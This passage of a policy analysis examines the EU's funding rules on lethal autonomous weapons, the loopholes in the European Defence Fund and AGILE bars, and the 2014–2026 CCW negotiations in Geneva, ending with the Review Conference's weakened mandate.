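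Turek also infers from the article's structure that international law does not already prohibit these weapons. If it did, the general bar would have covered them and lawmakers would not have needed a separate rule. This is in some tension with recital 24 of the AI Act, which leaves military AI to international law. The two are compatible if international law is the right place for rules on autonomous weapons but does not yet contain enough such rules. A funding rule can also be stricter than international law for other reasons, since the EU may decline to pay for a legal weapon.

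### What the fund can still pay for

Two changes made the final text much narrower than the Parliament's first version.

The word "possibility" in the regulation can be read in two ways. A drone might have one setting in which an operator approves each strike and another in which it attacks anyone it classifies as a soldier. On a literal reading, the EDF could fund this drone because it offers the possibility of control, even if the buyer intended to use only the automatic setting. The Commission could take a stricter view and treat the automatic setting as the weapon, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

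The other change limits the ban to strikes against humans. A weapon like the Harpy seems to be eligible because it targets radar equipment, but people usually operate a radar, and a strike may kill them. The regulation does not specify whether that counts as a strike against humans. Turek reads the phrase to mean weapons that target people, which would leave the Harpy eligible.

The exception for defensive systems is odd given this limit on the bar, because a gun that shoots down missiles doesn't strike humans and would be eligible anyway. Lawmakers may have added the exception to reassure governments and industry. If it does change what is eligible, it must do so for defensive systems that can hit people, such as an automatic gun guarding a base.

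Software that recommends targets is also eligible, provided someone can still refuse them, and this includes the system whose operator approves a hundred targets an hour. The exclusion applies only to EU money, so governments can develop the excluded weapons with their own funds and build on what EDF projects produce. For example, a consortium might use an EDF grant to develop navigation software for a drone that an operator controls, and a government could later pay to install it in a drone that nobody controls. The regulation also leaves arms exports to national governments.

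Clapp's remark that LAWS "could in theory already qualify for EU funding" is correct under SIPRI's broad definition of LAWS, and not only in theory, because the EDF can fund many of them. Under the Parliament's narrower 2018 definition, it is correct only for LAWS that attack objects and perhaps for some defensive systems. Clapp also writes that any research project on autonomous weapons must involve meaningful human control, which is stricter than the regulation. The remark about funding also covers two other programmes, for joint arms purchases and ammunition production, but Clapp quotes no rule from either.

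### Who checks the projects

A consortium that applies to the EDF begins by assessing the ethics of its own project. According to Turek, the Commission asks in its guidelines which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important decisions. The Commission then screens the answers with independent experts, looks more closely at proposals that raise serious ethical issues, and must reject any it finds unacceptable.

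ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It has a point, since the screening starts from what applicants choose to disclose, and a company has little reason to stress that its drone could work without an operator. But ENAAT does not identify a funded weapon that breaks the rule. It notes that no company was excluded from the 2021 round, but this refers to exclusion for misconduct under the EU's general financial rules, so it is poor evidence about the ethics checks.

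Outsiders could judge more easily if they knew how the Commission interprets "meaningful human control". Turek recommended inviting European Defence Fund (EDF) officials to the international talks on autonomous weapons to explain how they apply this test. Some governments that voted for the phrase in the regulation have opposed it in those talks.

### AGILE, the 2027 programme

The Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million programme for fast defence innovation, on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026), it will support 20 to 30 projects. The money is mainly for small and medium-sized companies, whose products should be ready for armed forces within one to three years. A single company can apply to AGILE, whereas a European Defence Fund project usually needs partners from at least three countries.

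The Greens/EFA group said that the programme would not fund lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), which contains the agreed text, confirms this. However, Article 9 repeats the EDF rule almost word for word, including its limits: the "possibility" of control, the restriction to strikes against humans and the defensive exception. Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament* reported that this time governments had themselves added such a rule to their negotiating position in June.

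The checks are quicker than the EDF's. The Commission can select a project based on the company's own declaration that it is eligible, without asking for supporting documents at that stage. It must complete a full evaluation before it pays anything, and cancel the agreement if the company does not qualify. According to the preamble, checks on autonomous weapons should also cause no delays and no undue paperwork. A company that misdescribed its weapon could therefore win an award but should not receive money, provided the later evaluation catches the problem. The list of outside experts who may help with evaluations will stay secret.

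AGILE may also have a gap that matters less in the EDF. Besides development, it pays to help armies adopt new products, for instance by finding buyers and pooling their orders. The rule on autonomous weapons covers only "actions for the development of" such weapons, while the next line of the same article excludes all "actions related to cluster munitions". Read literally, the rule would allow AGILE to help a company find buyers for an autonomous weapon developed with other money. The Commission would probably refuse such a project, but using the broader wording for both would have made the text clearer.

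## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Recital 24 of the AI Act leaves military AI to international law. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether that law needs new rules for autonomous weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### How one state can stop the talks

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and five protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

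The 128 parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, which can start work on a new protocol. By long practice they decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. The agenda also needs consensus, so a delegation that refuses to accept it can prevent a meeting from formally starting.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others adopt it and stay out. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the same government can instead block the protocol for everyone.

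### From guiding principles to a draft

The first meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed its eleven guiding principles. According to these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and contain no prohibitions.

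States disagreed about what to do next. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options they put forward in those years, which ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. The December 2021 review conference did not choose between them. It gave the group two more five-day sessions in 2022, according to GGE on LAWS (2022).

In 2023 the parties agreed to give the group a more specific task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* reproduces this mandate. An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the wording. In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft, which delegates call the rolling text, and he revised it as states commented.

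Clapp's April 2025 briefing leaves out the 2023 mandate and the rolling text, although both already existed. It also omits the resolutions on autonomous weapons that the UN General Assembly passed in December 2023 and December 2024. A member of the Parliament who relied on the briefing would not have known that states already had a draft.

### What the rolling text would prohibit and restrict

Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict the use of the rest. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a wider ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people, and for limits on the others.

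The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers and applies to any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it destroys only objects. The Harpy drone is therefore a LAWS under this draft, even when a commander has carefully chosen where and when to release it. A system whose operator approves each target is not a LAWS, even at a hundred approvals an hour, because each approval is an intervention.

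The prohibited tier includes weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also bars states from using a lethal autonomous weapon system if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. This rule would cover a swarm that hunted for targets across a city for days when nobody could predict what it would hit. But IHL already forbids such an attack with any weapon, so most of the prohibited tier restates existing law. Restating the law would still have some use, because a government could no longer argue that the old rules don't cover the new technology.

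For the remaining weapons, the central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has long favoured "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch. The Parliament's resolutions use "control", which suggests that someone can also intervene afterwards. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount required depends on the circumstances. A commander who releases a Harpy over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships operate might need to limit only its area and flight time. Near a port full of merchant ships with similar radars, the commander might need to be able to call it off, or choose another weapon.

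The draft lists measures that would provide this control. States should limit which types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, and where, for how long and how many times it can do so. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including through machine learning during use. It should also have an off switch or a mechanism that destroys or disables it. With such a mechanism, a drone cut off by jamming could still destroy itself when its time limit expired.

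These measures are weaker than the prohibitions because the draft uses "should" for them, which normally signals a recommendation in a legal text. The draft also does not explicitly ban weapons that target people. Its closest provision is that states should restrict LAWS to "military objects", and governments could dispute whether a soldier is one.

### What the experts settled in September 2026

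The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The agreed elements describe what a LAWS is, confirm that IHL applies, require human judgement and control, and cover testing, risk reduction and accountability. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of "growing polarization".

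States made large concessions to reach this result. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been removed, and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, many of them "partly fundamental". The December draft is therefore a guide to the final elements but not to their exact wording.

The report left open whether the elements should become law. It recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse them and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would solve nothing.

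### The American, Russian and Chinese positions

Clapp also describes the positions of the United States, Russia and China, but the three have since had to respond to a proposal for negotiations, and their actions in 2026 are a better guide to their current positions.

The American position hardened. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolution of December 2024. On 29 October 2026, the United States and Israel joined them in voting against a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The votes differed partly because the texts did. The 2024 resolution mainly arranged consultations in New York, while the 2026 one called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines at the Review Conference.

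Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts human control as an important means of complying with international humanitarian law but wants each state to choose the "forms and methods", which would make it hard for governments to accuse one another of lacking such control. Russia also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

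China's position was less clear. It said it supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technology within the CCW, which sounds closer to the position of the treaty's supporters than to Russia's. It was not among the five states that opposed the October resolution. However, it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage and did not commit to a binding protocol.

### Counting the support for negotiations

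Campaigners and journalists cite several totals, which measure different things. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) counted 42 states behind a joint statement on negotiations at the GGE's September 2025 session. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026. Its count rose to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the Review Conference.

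| Date | States | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Joined a statement that they were ready to negotiate in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| August 2026 | over 70, including 66 CCW parties | Had said that they were ready for such negotiations |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | Voted for the First Committee's resolution on negotiating "an instrument" |
| November 2026 | 98 | Open to negotiating a protocol, by the campaign's tally |

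The figure of 163 is the most reliable because it comes from a recorded vote, with five against and nine abstentions, but it reflects the weakest commitment. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, and UN members outside the CCW could also vote. The campaign's count of 98 is more relevant to a treaty, although it depends on how campaigners interpreted each government's statement, and being open to negotiating a protocol is a weaker position than supporting a ban. Either count would have been enough to start negotiations by majority vote, but the CCW does not make decisions that way.

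### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty proposed two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, and on the third day its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

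Britain, France and Germany backed negotiations but wanted to leave the legal form open. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument", according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the countries resisting binding rules.

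On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates carried on informally behind closed doors. The fullest account of how the wording changed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

- On Thursday evening, delegates were still choosing between "negotiate" and "consider and formulate", and between a protocol and an "instrument or instruments".
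- On Friday afternoon, a compromise text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night, this shrank to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

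The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, treaty supporters gained little from giving up the word "protocol" earlier in the night. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group has until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form. It is due to meet in March 2027 and again from August to September.

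The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Yet voluntary guidelines would fulfil it, and any party can still veto the text or its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward", according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", while the ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a binding treaty.

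### The European Union in Geneva

All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995, so it can speak but not block decisions. Russia's objection to the agenda was largely about the EU's right to speak. In recent years the EU has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia accused it of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion".

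The dispute began before the Review Conference. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without an agenda, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer segment would stop. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, objected that this would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also opposed Russia's terms, so the sides differed from those in the dispute over a treaty.

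Stanciuc reports that Russia kept observers out of the November talks. EU governments could still speak for themselves. They agree that humans must control the use of force, and all of them voted for the European Defence Fund's bar on certain autonomous weapons. But they disagreed about new international law. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sought a binding protocol, while France and Germany left the legal form open. The governments therefore lack the common position in favour of a ban that the Parliament has wanted since 2018.

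A united EU would probably not have changed the outcome in November, because Russia could also have vetoed a joint European proposal. European unity would matter more if supporters of a treaty took it to another forum.

### Inside or outside the CCW

The United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to the CCW, so a protocol they accepted could restrain the armed forces that matter most. Britain considers the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject because it grounds the discussions in IHL. Russia calls it the best platform and says discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia also has an obvious motive for supporting the convention, since it can veto decisions there.

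A separate treaty would not need the consent of the states that oppose it. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions as separate treaties, after the CCW had failed to produce comparable bans. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" on the same model. Herlofson would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions in the CCW.

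The mine treaty also shows the weakness of this route. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if they expected to fight an army that used such weapons. Fotyga raised a similar fear in the Parliament in 2018, that a ban would bind only the countries that obey international law.

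Supporters can answer that a treaty also affects countries outside it, because manufacturers lose customers and governments face political consequences for using a weapon that many others have banned. That effect may be weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines. A mine is easy to recognise, but the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software, so outsiders may struggle to prove whether an army used it autonomously.

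States could draft a treaty outside the CCW while the expert group works until 2028. A credible alternative might push the opponents to compromise in the CCW, or give them a reason to stop trying. Much would depend on whether France and Germany, two of Europe's largest arms producers, joined the treaty. They have so far not committed to binding rules even inside the CCW.
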